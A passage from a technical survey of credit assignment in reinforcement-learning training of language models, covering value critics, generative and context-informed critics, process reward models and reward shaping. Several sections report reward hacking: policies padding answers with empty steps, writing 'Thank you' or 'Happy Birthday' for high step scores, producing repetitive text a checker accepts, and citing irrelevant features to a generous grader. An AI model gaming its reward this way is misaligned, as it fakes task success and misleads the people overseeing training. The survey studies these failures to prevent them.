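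This weighting may be poorly suited to token-level credit assignment, because it gives the least weight to the prompts where token choices matter most. With rewards of 0 and 1 and 16 responses per prompt, a prompt whose responses all get the same reward has four times the weight of one that the policy solves half the time. But the forking values along a response sum to V₀(1 − V₀) on average, which is largest at a success rate of one half. Zhou and colleagues set λ to 1 for EasyPPO, so the critic acts only as a baseline and their results do not test this concern.

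The third change splits the critic's batch into four smaller ones, so that gradient clipping confines an outlier's effect to one of them. The table gives each method's best validation score on open-ended coding (FrontierCS), mathematics (AIME 2024) and question answering with a search tool (Search-R1).

| Method | FrontierCS | AIME 2024 | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
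| PPO, policy's data filtered | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| Categorical critic | 10.43 | 63.13 | 42.33 |
| VAPO | 5.58 | 54.90 | 40.36 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

The categorical critic from *Start Classifying* (2026) divides the range of possible rewards into bins, predicts a probability for each, and uses the probability-weighted average as the value. Training uses a classification loss with smoothed targets instead of squared error. *Start Classifying* reports better calibrated values and consistent gains over PPO and DAPO on Qwen models of 4 to 7 billion parameters. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, the categorical critic beat PPO only on the search task, and its explained variance on coding approached 1 only after the policy had collapsed.

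VAPO also did worse than ordinary PPO on two of the three tasks, although Zhou and colleagues tested it without its imitation loss and on a different model. Fixes tuned on one model and task may not work on others.

Best scores understate the difference in stability, because a later collapse doesn't lower a run's best score. Every baseline collapsed on at least one task, while EasyPPO did not collapse on any. Most of these results come from one run per method, but Zhou and colleagues repeated the coding experiment with three critic initialisations. All three EasyPPO runs stayed stable, while two of the three runs that only filtered the policy's data collapsed.

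## Critics that reason or see extra information

The fixes so far change how a value head learns, but it still has to predict a value from the prefix alone in a single forward pass. Some researchers think one pass allows too little computation, so they let the critic write out its reasoning before it predicts. Others think the prefix leaves out information the critic needs, so they also give it reference answers or other responses to the same prompt.

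### Is one forward pass enough?

A critic predicting the value after the "40" in the shirt problem has to compute the correct price, detect that the policy is taxing the wrong amount, and estimate how often this policy corrects such errors. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can perform in one pass.

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, support this idea with complexity theory. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the input. The class TC⁰ contains those that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve, which leaves no room for long chains of dependent steps. The argument has four parts:

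1. In one pass, a transformer of constant depth and limited numerical precision can compute only functions in TC⁰.
2. Earlier theoretical work constructed decision processes whose optimal values are as hard to compute as anything in P.
3. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, as most theorists believe, no such transformer can compute those values in one pass.
4. A transformer that writes intermediate tokens can compute everything in P, because each token becomes input to the next pass. The number of tokens may have to grow polynomially with the problem.

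This is a worst-case result about constructed problems. It does not show that values are this hard to compute for ordinary mathematics responses, or that a single pass cannot approximate them well. It also concerns optimal values, while a critic must estimate the values of the current policy. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee assumes unlimited reasoning and so does not cover the critic they built, which generates at most 1,024 tokens.

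If the argument is right, larger value heads should not be much better than small ones. Shan and colleagues trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the values of a fixed policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, using ten random seeds per size. The error of the value heads hardly changed with size but varied sharply between seeds. Critics that reasoned before predicting had lower errors at every size, and their errors fell as size increased.

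Other explanations also fit this result. Li and colleagues, who identified value flattening, reduced a critic's error by training it at fewer positions, without giving it extra computation or information. They also found flattening in FrozenLake, where the agent's position on the grid determines its chance of success. The critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate as the grid grew, although the training setup stayed the same. The weakness of value heads therefore seems to come at least partly from how they learn.

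### The Generative Actor-Critic

Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC), by Shan and colleagues, keeps the critic's ordinary output layer and has the critic write its value estimate as text. The prompt contains the problem, the partial solution, the policy's size and its recent average success rate. It also includes instructions to judge the problem's difficulty, infer the policy's ability from its partial solution, look for progress, errors or confusion, and estimate the chance of success. The critic ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, which the algorithm divides by 10. Because reasoning at every token would take too much compute, the critic evaluates segments of about 120 tokens.

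Training has three stages:

1. **Imitation.** GPT-5 writes value estimates with reasoning for prefixes from 12,800 problems, and the critic learns to imitate them.
2. **Reinforcement learning with a frozen policy.** The critic predicts a value v and receives a reward of 1 − (R − v)², which is highest on average when v is the true value. An unreadable prediction receives 0.
3. **Joint training.** The policy and the critic learn together, so the critic can follow the changing policy.

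The table gives the mean squared error against Monte Carlo values. The description of the policy is its size and average success rate.

| Critic | With description of policy | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted only | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, prompted only | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base after imitation | 0.137 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base after reinforcement learning | 0.051 | 0.058 |

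GPT-5 predicts poorly because knowing whether a solution is right is not enough to predict what this particular policy will do next. Imitation brings the critic only to about GPT-5's level, and most of the further improvement comes from training on real outcomes. Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage reached 0.056. Some of the remaining error is noise in the Monte Carlo values, since an average of 16 continuations has a variance of up to 0.016.

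In a separate comparison, GenAC had an error of 0.053 and a value head had an error of 0.067 on problems like those in training. The gap was wider on MATH500 (0.080 versus 0.131) and on science questions (0.030 versus 0.058).

Shan and colleagues also tested whether each critic could pick the best of several possible next segments.

| Number of candidates | Chance | Value head | GenAC |
|---|---|---|---|
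| 2 | 0.500 | 0.604 | 0.711 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.388 | 0.492 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.204 | 0.332 |

Even an exact critic would score below 1 on this test, because the "best" candidate is the one with the highest average over 32 continuations, and chance can change the order of close candidates.

GenAC improved the policy much less than it improved prediction. After 200 training steps, the policy averaged 51.90 percent on six mathematics benchmarks with GenAC, 50.39 with VC-PPO's pretrained value head and 50.22 with GRPO. Over three seeds, VC-PPO averaged 50.85 and its best run reached 51.23, while GenAC had only one run. Nearly nine-tenths of GenAC's lead in the main comparison comes from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have 30 and 40 problems.

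One likely reason is that Shan and colleagues set λ to 1 for the policy, so the critic is only a baseline and training makes little use of its better ranking of next segments. GenAC also uses about twice as much compute per training step as PPO.

### Learning from other responses

In-Context Value Learning (Manvi et al.) gives the critic extra information rather than more time to reason. Along with the prefix, the critic reads other rollouts of the same prompt, each with its reward. Manvi et al. argue that a critic must know what counts as a correct answer and how the policy behaves, and that a prefix reveals little about either. The average reward estimates the value of the prompt, and the rollouts show which approaches the policy tends to take and how they turn out.

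Manvi and colleagues trained a critic on groups of 32 rollouts from Qwen3-1.7B. It predicts the probability of success at every token without writing any reasoning. The context for each prediction leaves out that rollout's own reward and later tokens.

They measured the squared error at nine positions in each of 16 responses, using eight continuations per position as the reference.

| Critic | First third | Middle third | Last third |
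|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix only | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| With other rollouts | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The error fell by more than half in every part of the response, but the ordinary critic is a weak baseline. Always predicting 0.50 would give a squared error of at most 0.25, and the ordinary critic's error was higher than that in the middle third.

The critic's predictions improved with more rollouts in its context. On AMC 2023 and AIME 2025 problems, its classification loss fell in proportion to k^(−0.16), where k is the number of rollouts. Each doubling cut the loss by about 10 percent, and going from 1 rollout to 32 cut it by 43 percent. This trend cannot continue forever, because even exact values leave the outcome uncertain. Some of the gain may come from a better estimate of the prompt's difficulty, which GRPO already gets from the group mean.

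Manvi and colleagues tested whether noisy training targets were the main problem by training other critics to copy the predictions of the critic that reads rollouts. These predictions are much less noisy than single outcomes. On new problems, a critic that saw only the prefix reached a correlation of 0.57 with the original predictions, and one that also saw the reference answer reached 0.70. Less noisy targets alone were therefore not enough for these critics to match the original, although the test measures agreement with another critic, not with actual success rates.

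The next table gives accuracy after a short round of training on 1,024 samples.

| Method | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.48 | 72.35 | 45.55 |
| GRPO | 18.96 | 79.60 | 58.05 |
| PPO, prefix-only critic, λ = 0.99 | 17.29 | 78.90 | 55.08 |
| PPO, prefix-only critic, λ = 0 | 11.46 | 71.50 | 47.81 |
| PPO, critic with other rollouts, λ = 0.99 | 16.56 | 79.75 | 57.42 |
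| PPO, critic with other rollouts, λ = 0 | 29.27 | 84.65 | 70.31 |

At λ = 0, credit comes entirely from changes in the critic's predictions. This setting worsened results with the ordinary critic and improved them with the critic that sees other rollouts, as expected if only the second critic tracks the effects of individual tokens.

It is less clear why the better critic helped so little at λ = 0.99. It scored slightly higher than the ordinary critic on MATH500 and AMC 2023 but slightly lower on AIME 2025. The observed reward has little weight early in a long response, although Manvi and colleagues say that this setting relies mostly on observed rewards. A thousand tokens before the end, the reward's weight in a token's credit is only 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. A more likely explanation is that λ = 0.99 spreads the credit for each change in value over roughly the 100 tokens before it.

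The figure of 1,024 samples also understates how much data the method used. The samples are one response from each of 1,024 prompts that already had groups of rollouts, and the count appears to leave out the rollouts in the critic's context. If the critic read the other 31 rollouts in each group, the method used 31,744 more responses, in addition to the critic's own training data. A fairer comparison would also let GRPO train on those responses.

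All the experiments used a single 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with rewards of 0 or 1. The critic stayed fixed, and Manvi and colleagues computed its values only once, before the policy began to change. The results therefore do not show that the critic would remain accurate over a long training run.

Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Critic More*, do use λ = 0 in continuing online training, but for much larger units. The policy extends a stored prefix by up to 10,000 tokens in several ways, and the critic's prediction at the end of each extension takes the place of the reward. The critic is the same language model as the policy, and its prompt includes a correct solution if the policy has found one before. The method trusts the critic on a problem only if three conditions hold:

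- its recent average error over all problems is low;
- its last recorded error on that problem is lower still;
- the policy has solved the problem at least once.

Otherwise, the policy finishes its responses and learns from the actual rewards.

On olympiad proofs, Qwen3-4B-Thinking reached a peak score of 20.57 percent with this method and 18.50 percent with GRPO. It passed GRPO's peak with 40 percent of the compute for generating text. Progress levelled off early when Wen and colleagues used the critic on every problem or shortened the extensions to 2,000 tokens. The critic could apparently judge long stretches of reasoning but not shorter ones, so reliable token-level credit as training continues remains unproven.

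### Which extra information is safe

The critic is not part of the finished model, so it can use information that the policy never sees. But some information would distort the policy's training. Write z for the extra information and v(z) for the critic's prediction just before a token. At λ = 1, the token's credit is R − v(z), and subtracting the prediction changes the expected gradient at that prefix by

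−E[ v(z) · ∇log π(yₜ | prefix) ]

If z is independent of the next token given the prefix, this average splits into a product:

E[ v(z) ] · E[ ∇log π(yₜ | prefix) ] = E[ v(z) ] · 0 = 0

The second factor is zero for the same reason that an ordinary baseline does not bias the gradient. A critic that predicts badly may add noise, but it does not change the expected gradient.

If the extra information reveals the next token, an accurate critic predicts 0.10 just before the policy writes "40" and 0.975 just before it writes "30". These predictions equal the average reward after each token, so both tokens receive zero credit on average and the policy learns nothing from the choice. A critic that sees the reward predicts it exactly, so every token receives zero credit. When Manvi and colleagues gave a critic the complete rollout and its reward, the critic's training loss fell to zero and its predictions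 did not correlate with those of their main critic.

GRPO's group mean contains a small, harmless leak of this kind, because it includes the response's own reward.

*Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) correctly describes independence as a sufficient condition. Manvi and colleagues call it necessary, but a critic that ignores the extra information does no harm, whatever that information contains. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) contains an earlier version of the condition. It lets value functions use future events but removes any information about the agent's actions. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) proves that any extra signal that depends on the current state of the environment leaves the policy gradient unbiased, and proposes tests for choosing useful signals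 before or after training.

Under this condition, a critic can safely use:

- a reference answer, an official solution or a grading rubric;
- independently sampled responses to the same prompt, with their rewards;
- the current hidden state of a tool or environment.

It cannot safely use the rest of the response, its reward, or later feedback from a grader or tool.

Leaks can also be indirect. If the critic trains on a response before scoring it, the critic's weights may already contain information about the reward, so Venkatraman and colleagues score each response first. Filtering out groups whose responses all succeed or all fail can also leak the reward, because a critic that sees 31 failures from a group of 32 can infer that the remaining response succeeded.

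For λ below 1, independence is not enough to keep the gradient unbiased, because the credit also includes the critic's predictions made after the token. The gradient remains unbiased if those predictions are exact, because their average over the extra information is then the token's true value. Errors in them bias the gradient, as critic errors usually do.

In principle, most of this safe information is redundant for an ideal critic. The prompt already determines the correct answer, as Qi and colleagues point out, and a critic with an exact model of the policy could predict its behavior without other rollouts. With the extra information, a real critic doesn't have to infer these things, so the two diagnoses overlap. A hidden environment state is different because it can contain facts that no amount of reasoning about the prefix would reveal.

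### Answers, solutions, rubrics and other responses

Venkatraman and colleagues compared critics with and without extra information at λ = 1, where the extra information can help only by reducing noise. Qi and colleagues tested extra information as an optional part of BPCO, their recipe for stable critics. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison at several batch sizes.

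| Study | Extra information | Task | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venkatraman and colleagues | Solved grid | Sudoku | Large gain in training reward |
| Venkatraman and colleagues | Reference answer | Reasoning puzzles | Smaller gain in training reward |
| Venkatraman and colleagues | Three other responses with rewards | Predicting program inputs and outputs | Gain in training reward |
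| Qi and colleagues | Reference answer | 1,460 mathematics problems | Faster training, but an earlier decline on AIME 2025 |
| Qi and colleagues | Reference answer | 40,300 mathematics problems | Faster training and higher AIME 2025 accuracy |
| Qi and colleagues | Official solution, for 7,300 of the problems | 40,300 mathematics problems | Modest gain |
| Qi and colleagues | Grading rubric | Open-ended prompts | No gain |
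| Wei and colleagues | Reference answer and solution | Mathematics | At most 0.9 points' difference in validation accuracy |

Extra information seems most useful when the critic would otherwise have to solve a hard problem. To judge a half-filled Sudoku grid, an ordinary critic must work out whether any valid solution remains, while a critic with the solved grid only has to compare the two grids. The ordinary critic did worse than the group mean on Sudoku, and the critic with the solved grid did better.

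The experiment that gave the critic three other responses tests the idea behind In-Context Value Learning online. Those responses were already in the training group, so the critic needed no extra samples. This critic beat both the ordinary critic and the group mean, which suggests that other responses can help even when the policy keeps changing and the context is small.

Better prediction does not always help the policy. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the critic that saw the answer and solution explained 97 percent of the variance in rewards at the last token, compared with 53 percent for the ordinary critic, but the two were almost the same near the start of a response. By the last token, the policy has usually committed to an answer and has few important choices left, so better predictions there can remove little harmful noise. The rubrics also raised explained variance without raising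 the reward, possibly because the task was already easy, as Qi and colleagues suggest.

The overfitting on 1,460 problems probably has a similar cause to the gains on the larger set. Giving the critic the answer helped the policy fit its training problems faster, but on the small set this soon stopped improving its performance on new problems. The experiment also used λ = 0.99, so errors in the critic's later predictions could bias the policy. For example, a critic given the answer might reward any text that moves towards that answer, even if the reasoning is poor.

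Self-distillation can also use a reference answer, but it changes the training objective by training the policy to imitate a model that has seen the answer. In the comparison by Manvi and colleagues, self-distillation reached 19.98 percent on AIME 2025, while their critic at λ = 0 reached 29.27 percent. However, self-distillation can learn from feedback on the finished response, which an unbiased critic cannot use.

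The leave-one-out baseline is the simplest critic with extra information, since it predicts the average reward of the other responses and ignores the prefix. Venkatraman and colleagues combine it with an ordinary value head in a method called TETHER:

baseline = (1 − ρ) · leave-one-out mean + ρ · value head's prediction

TETHER sets ρ to minimise the prediction error on earlier batches, so a response's own reward does not affect its baseline. It beat the value head alone on all four tasks but did worse than the group mean on Sudoku, where the value head was weakest.

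### Both critics on the recovered error

In the recovered error, the value falls from 0.80 to 0.10 when the policy writes "40", then rises to 1 when the policy corrects itself. An accurate generative critic could track these changes closely. Before the slip, it would find no error and give a score of 8. It would then detect that the policy was applying the tax to the wrong amount and give a 1. After the correction, it would give a 10.

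GenAC would still reward the slip with +0.20, as even a perfect critic does at λ = 1, and give the correction +0.90. If both fall within one segment of about 120 tokens that begins just before the slip, both receive +0.20. Setting λ = 0 would not separate them either, because every token in the segment would get the same change in value.

A critic that reads other rollouts can compare what happened after similar steps. Among 31 other responses to this problem, about four would apply the discount correctly and then write "40", and most of those would end in failure. The chance that any of them would include a recovery is only 35 percent, so the critic may have to estimate the policy's chance of correcting itself from experience with other problems. The reference answer alone would not reveal that chance either. But even if the critic wrongly predicted 0 after the slip, the advantages with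 λ = 0 would be −0.80 for the "40" and +1.00 for the correction, close to the true −0.70 and +0.90.

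## Process reward models

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a response, such as a line or a paragraph. The meaning of the score depends on the labels used to train the model. A critic estimates the policy's chance of success, so even a perfect critic's estimates don't penalize a mistake that leaves that chance unchanged.

### What a step score measures

A step score can measure whether the step is correct, how likely the policy is to succeed after it, or how much the step changed that likelihood. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal et al., 2024) calls the last of these *progress*. Progress measured under the current policy is the step's advantage.

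Suppose the failed shirt response has five steps, one for each of the five choices. The correctness scores below are a hypothetical grader's estimates of the probability that each step is right.

| Step containing | Correctness score | Value after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening word | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Correct discount step | 0.95 | 0.80 | +0.20 |
| Connective | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0 |
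| "40" instead of "30" | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.70 |
| Wrong total, "34" | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |

A step's correctness depends only on the problem and the text, so a grader can learn to judge it without knowing the policy. But the grader gives the opening and the discount step the same score, even though only the discount step helps solve the problem.

The connective has a value of 0.80 because of the discount step before it. Setlur and colleagues show how ranking steps by value can mislead a search that keeps only the most promising partial solutions. In their example, the search keeps a step that lowered the chance of success by 0.05 and discards one that raised it by 0.20, because the step it keeps started from a better position.

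### Labels from people, continuations and models

PRM800K, a 2023 dataset, contains human labels for whether each step of a solution is correct. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on these labels. They first trained only a new value head for three passes over the data, then the whole model for one more.

Human labels measure correctness directly, but they are expensive, and annotators need a rule for steps that follow from an earlier mistake. For example, annotators would accept the last step of the shirt response, 30 + 4 = 34, if they checked only the arithmetic, but would reject it if they checked it against the problem.

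Math-Shepherd (2024) replaced the annotators with sampled continuations. Its labels therefore estimate value, although researchers often use them to judge correctness. Suppose a step gets a good label if at least one of eight continuations reaches the right answer. The policy recovers from the "40" one time in ten, so the mistake would get a good label 57 percent of the time. On a hard problem where the policy succeeds from a sound step only 5 percent of the time, that step would get a bad label 66 percent of the time. In the habitual error, every continuation fails, so even the correct discount step gets a bad label. Using the success rate as the label removes the cutoff but not the sampling noise.

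A language model can also act as the judge. *SAPO* (2026) prompts GPT-4o to explain where the first error occurs and then give its position, which determines the step labels. If the judge reports the error two steps too late, two bad steps get good labels. *PRISM* (2026) has the judge score every step as +1, 0 or −1 and instructs it to give −1 to any later step that depends on a wrong one. Under this rule, the "34" counts as wrong.

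### How well graders find errors

PRMBench, like ProcessBench, tests whether a grader can find the wrong steps in mathematical solutions. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting such results alongside accuracy on final answers, because recognising a wrong answer and locating the error are different abilities. It also warns that using the same family of judges for training and final evaluation makes the test circular.

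ProcessBench's F1 score combines how often a grader locates the first error in a flawed solution with how often it accepts a sound one. The PRM of Cheng and colleagues averaged 57.5 in 2025, compared with 56.5 for the best earlier PRM. A grader could score about 57.5 by accepting 80 percent of sound solutions and locating the first error in only 45 percent of flawed ones.

The same PRM was useful for choosing among finished answers. When it selected from 1,024 sampled answers to each MATH problem, its choice was correct 62.6 percent of the time, compared with 57.4 percent for the most common answer and 42.4 percent for a single sample.

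*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) trains a PRM to grade reasoning about how to expose bugs in code. On steps that people had checked, the PRM had an accuracy of 77.1 percent, a precision of 80.8 percent and a recall of 78.6 percent. If precision and recall were calculated with good steps as the positive class, the PRM accepted about a quarter of the bad steps. Its F1 score of 79.7 is not comparable with ProcessBench scores, because the task differs and the test scores a verdict on each step rather than the position of the first error.

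A grader's average error rate does not show which of its mistakes a policy could exploit. During training, the policy produces text unlike the grader's training data, and it produces more of whatever scores well.

### Why sums reward padding

The usual way to train on step scores is to treat each one as a reward that arrives at the last token of its step. A token's credit is then

credit for token t = outcome advantage + sum of step scores from t to the end − baseline

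The outcome advantage drops out when no one knows the correct answer. The sum causes trouble if most steps have positive scores. In the failed shirt response, it is

0.95 + 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 3.00

A correct two-step solution that scores 0.95 on each step totals only 1.90. Adding an outcome reward of 1 raises this to 2.90, which is still below 3.00. Any true but useless sentence that counts as a step adds another 0.95, so the policy can raise its reward by padding.

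If the step scores are given less weight, the wrong response can still win with more padding. With a weight of 0.1, the correct response leads by 1.19 to 0.30, but ten more empty steps would raise the wrong response to 1.25. Subtracting 0.5 from every score puts the correct response ahead by 0.90 to 0.50, but two more empty steps put the wrong response ahead again.

More accurate scores would not solve the problem either. The exact values after the wrong response's five steps sum to 2.30, while those of the correct solution sum to 0.80 + 1 = 1.80. Progress avoids this because it sums to R − V₀, which is −0.60 for the wrong response and +0.40 for the correct one.

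In one example from a training run by Cheng and colleagues, the policy wrote three steps of preliminary thinking and then six steps of solution. Summing gave the three thinking steps credits of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and every solution step a negative credit. Such updates teach the policy to think about the problem without solving it.

### Credit from the worst step

The remedy in *Stop Summation* is to judge a response by its worst step. Before summing, the method, called PURE, transforms the scores:

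new score of step i = scoreᵢ · exp(−scoreᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−scoreⱼ/T)

As the temperature T approaches 0, the worst step keeps its score and all others get 0. Every step up to and including the worst one then gets credit equal to the lowest score, and later steps get none. At T = 0.1, the setting in the experiments, the failed shirt response totals 0.07 and the correct one 0.95. Empty steps barely change either total.

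Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 MATH problems. When they summed the process rewards, training collapsed at step 25, with or without outcome rewards. By step 80, average accuracy was about 30 percent, below the untrained model's 39.5 percent. When they used the minimum instead of the sum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and reached the same MATH-500 accuracy as training with outcome rewards in about 30 percent as many steps.

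The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint. Both kinds of training on step scores use the minimum, and the one in the last column also uses outcome rewards for one problem in ten.

| Base model | Untrained | Outcome rewards only | Step scores only | Step scores and some outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
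| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The published average for step scores alone on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is 49.3, but the five benchmark results average 48.3. The combined method's average of 53.3 on that model depends heavily on AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems. The combined method scored 82.5 percent on it, while step scores alone and outcome rewards alone each scored 60. On the other four benchmarks, the three methods' averages were within 0.7 points of one another. The evidence for combining the rewards is better on the other two models, where the combined method still leads outcome rewards by more than three points when AMC is excluded.

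PURE did not prevent *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises its measured reward without doing the task better. Hacking occurred in every experiment that used step scores alone. In one run it began at training step 270, when the step-based reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The PRM gave these replies high scores because it scored each step from the preceding text, so the scores could not reflect that no solution would follow.

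Subtracting an average score once for every step is a different mistake. When Cheng and colleagues tried it, the policy produced responses with a single very long step, because merging steps reduces the total subtracted. If the average is 0.2 and two responses both total 0.6, the first step of a two-step response gets a credit of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, while the first step of a five-step response gets 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4.

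Checking one answer in ten kept training stable in the main experiments. But when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores on Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at step 365, within five updates of the first warning signs. The policy had started writing long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted, and the PRM had never learned to penalise repetition.

Minimum-based credit is also coarse. In the shirt response, the correct discount step gets the same credit as the "40". In the response that recovers from an error, the lowest score is still 0.05 after the policy corrects the mistake, so its step-based credit is as low as that of a wrong response. This could discourage self-correction. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes the opposite trend under outcome rewards. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as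 frequent while a version of the model trained without worked examples improved.

### Progress under another policy

Setlur and colleagues reward progress, but they measure it with a second policy, the *prover*. They sample the prover's continuations before and after each step and train a PRM to predict the change in its success rate. The policy being trained then receives

credit for a step = value after the step + α · prover's progress

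where the value is the policy's own and α sets the weight of the progress term. Using the policy as its own prover would bring no new information on average. The value before the step acts as a baseline, so the credit would be equivalent to 1 + α times the ordinary advantage, and only the size of the update would change. Accurate measurements could still reduce noise, as they do in VinePPO.

The prover needs to succeed more often from some steps than from others. If a strong prover succeeds 99 percent of the time before the "40" and 90 percent after it, the mistake lowers its success rate by only 0.09, compared with 0.70 under the original policy. For a prover that always fails, the difference would be zero.

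One prover that worked well was the policy itself, given several attempts at each continuation and counted as successful if any attempt was right. On a hard problem, a step that raises the policy's chance of success from 0.05 to 0.10 raises the chance of success in four attempts from 0.19 to 0.34, so the step's measured progress triples. On an easier problem, this prover can give a useful step almost no credit. The discount step's progress falls from +0.20 to +0.02, because at least one of four attempts almost always succeeds even without it.

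Training Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters with progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 6 percent over training with outcome rewards alone, and was five to six times as sample-efficient. Earlier PRMs with automatic labels had improved on outcome reward models by only 1 to 2 percent. Some of the gain may come from information in the prover rather than from finer-grained credit assignment. Setlur and colleagues partly answer this concern by showing that a prover weaker than the policy can also help.

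Changes in learned value predictions are useful only if the predictions are accurate. Gao and colleagues found that DistRL brought only limited gains when they paired it with unreliable implicit rewards.

### Shaping rewards and baselines

*Potential-based shaping*, which Setlur and colleagues trace to work by Ng and others in 1999, avoids rewarding padding even when the scores are wrong. It assigns each prefix a number Φ, called its potential, and rewards a step with the change:

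step reward = Φ(after the step) − Φ(before the step)

The intermediate potentials cancel when the rewards are added up. If every finished response has a potential of 0, the rewards total −Φ(prompt) for all responses to that prompt, so they cannot make one response preferable to another.

The invented correctness scores can serve as potentials. If the prompt and the finished response both have potential 0, the five rewards in the shirt problem are +0.95, 0, 0, −0.90 and −0.05, which sum to 0. An empty step that leaves the score at 0.95 gets a reward of 0.

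If the algorithm adds up all the rewards from a step to the end, including the outcome reward R, the result is

credit = R − Φ(before the step)

This is the credit from a critic at λ = 1, with the potential in place of the critic's prediction. Experiments with such critics, including the generative critic of Shan and colleagues, therefore also test this form of shaping.

An inaccurate critic at λ = 1 adds noise, whereas an inaccurate PRM can bias the policy towards one option. Suppose the policy can either write an empty sentence or continue directly, and the value is 0.60 in both cases. If the critic wrongly predicts 0.90 before the choice, the advantages of both options are 0.30 too low, so the error favours neither. If a PRM adds 0.95 for the empty sentence, it favours writing that sentence, and averaging over more responses does not remove the bias. The bonus is larger than the true gap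 of 0.875 between "30" and "40".

Shan and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer critics to PRMs. The drawback of this protection is that credit at λ = 1 still contains all the noise from later tokens. An algorithm can remove that noise by using only the reward at the current step, but then the potentials no longer cancel, and errors in them can change what the policy learns.

The progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues work in this second way. Summed to the end of the response, they would equal the outcome reward minus a baseline. But each step receives only its own progress reward, so a poorly matched prover can change the objective. Suppose converting fractions to decimals raises the policy's chance of success by 0.10 and lowers the prover's by 0.30. If the prover's change is weighted by α = 0.5, the step's net credit is 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05, and the policy learns to avoid a useful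 step.

### Training against a flawed grader

In mathematics, researchers can check the answer but rarely have a perfect way to score the reasoning, so reward hacking of step scores is hard to measure. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task where a computer can determine the reasons exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model explains why a set of access rules allows or blocks a request with ten features, such as the user's role. Because there are only 124,416 possible requests, a program can find every minimal set of features that settles the decision. An explanation's true score rises when it cites features that matter and falls when it cites others.

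The researchers trained the model for 150 steps with either the exact score or one of several flawed ones, and recorded the exact score throughout. The model started at 0.731 on rules it had not trained on.

| Training score | Final training score | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | same as true score | 0.871 |
| Whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Whether the explanation includes the relevant features | 0.974 | 0.692 |
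| Whether the decision is right | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The scores in the second and third rows do not penalise irrelevant features, so the model learned to cite more of them. In one late response it cited eight features when three determined the decision. This is the same padding strategy as in the shirt example, but here one score covers the whole explanation instead of a sum over steps, so taking the minimum over steps would not have prevented it.

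When the outcome reward checked only the decision, almost every response was correct. In 137 of the 150 steps, all the responses in a group had the same reward, which provided no training signal. Exact grading of the reasons was useful here because the model had little left to learn from the outcome reward.

Before any training, Arunkumar and colleagues tested how often each grader preferred the worse of two explanations. The error rate was 50 percent for the check on the decision and 21 percent for the check on whether the features determine the decision. This test, the direction of a grader's errors and a short trial run together predicted which kind of failure would follow. At a given error rate, graders that were too generous did more damage than graders that were too strict. A language-model judge did no measurable harm. In ten further runs with other models and settings, the generous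 grader in the second row always lowered the true score relative to exact training. The size of the drop varied, and it exceeded two standard errors in seven of the runs.

### DeepSeek's objections

*DeepSeek-R1* lists PRMs among its unsuccessful early attempts and gives three reasons:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one fine-grained step.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be unsatisfactory, and human labelling does not scale.
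- A PRM that is itself a model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes additional resources.

The report gives no measurements from these attempts and says that the failures do not show that PRMs cannot work. It also documents hacking of a different reward model, which scored the helpfulness of whole responses. The reward from that model kept rising while performance on competitive programming fell. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek also avoided neural reward models when training R1-Zero, the version that learned without worked examples, because of concern about hacking.

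Later evidence supports the third objection most clearly. *Stop Summation* found hacking in every run that relied on a PRM alone, even with the improved credit rule. In one of those runs, hacking began after 270 steps, whereas R1-Zero trained for more than 8,000. Steps in different systems are not equivalent, but longer training gives a policy more chances to find a grader's weaknesses.

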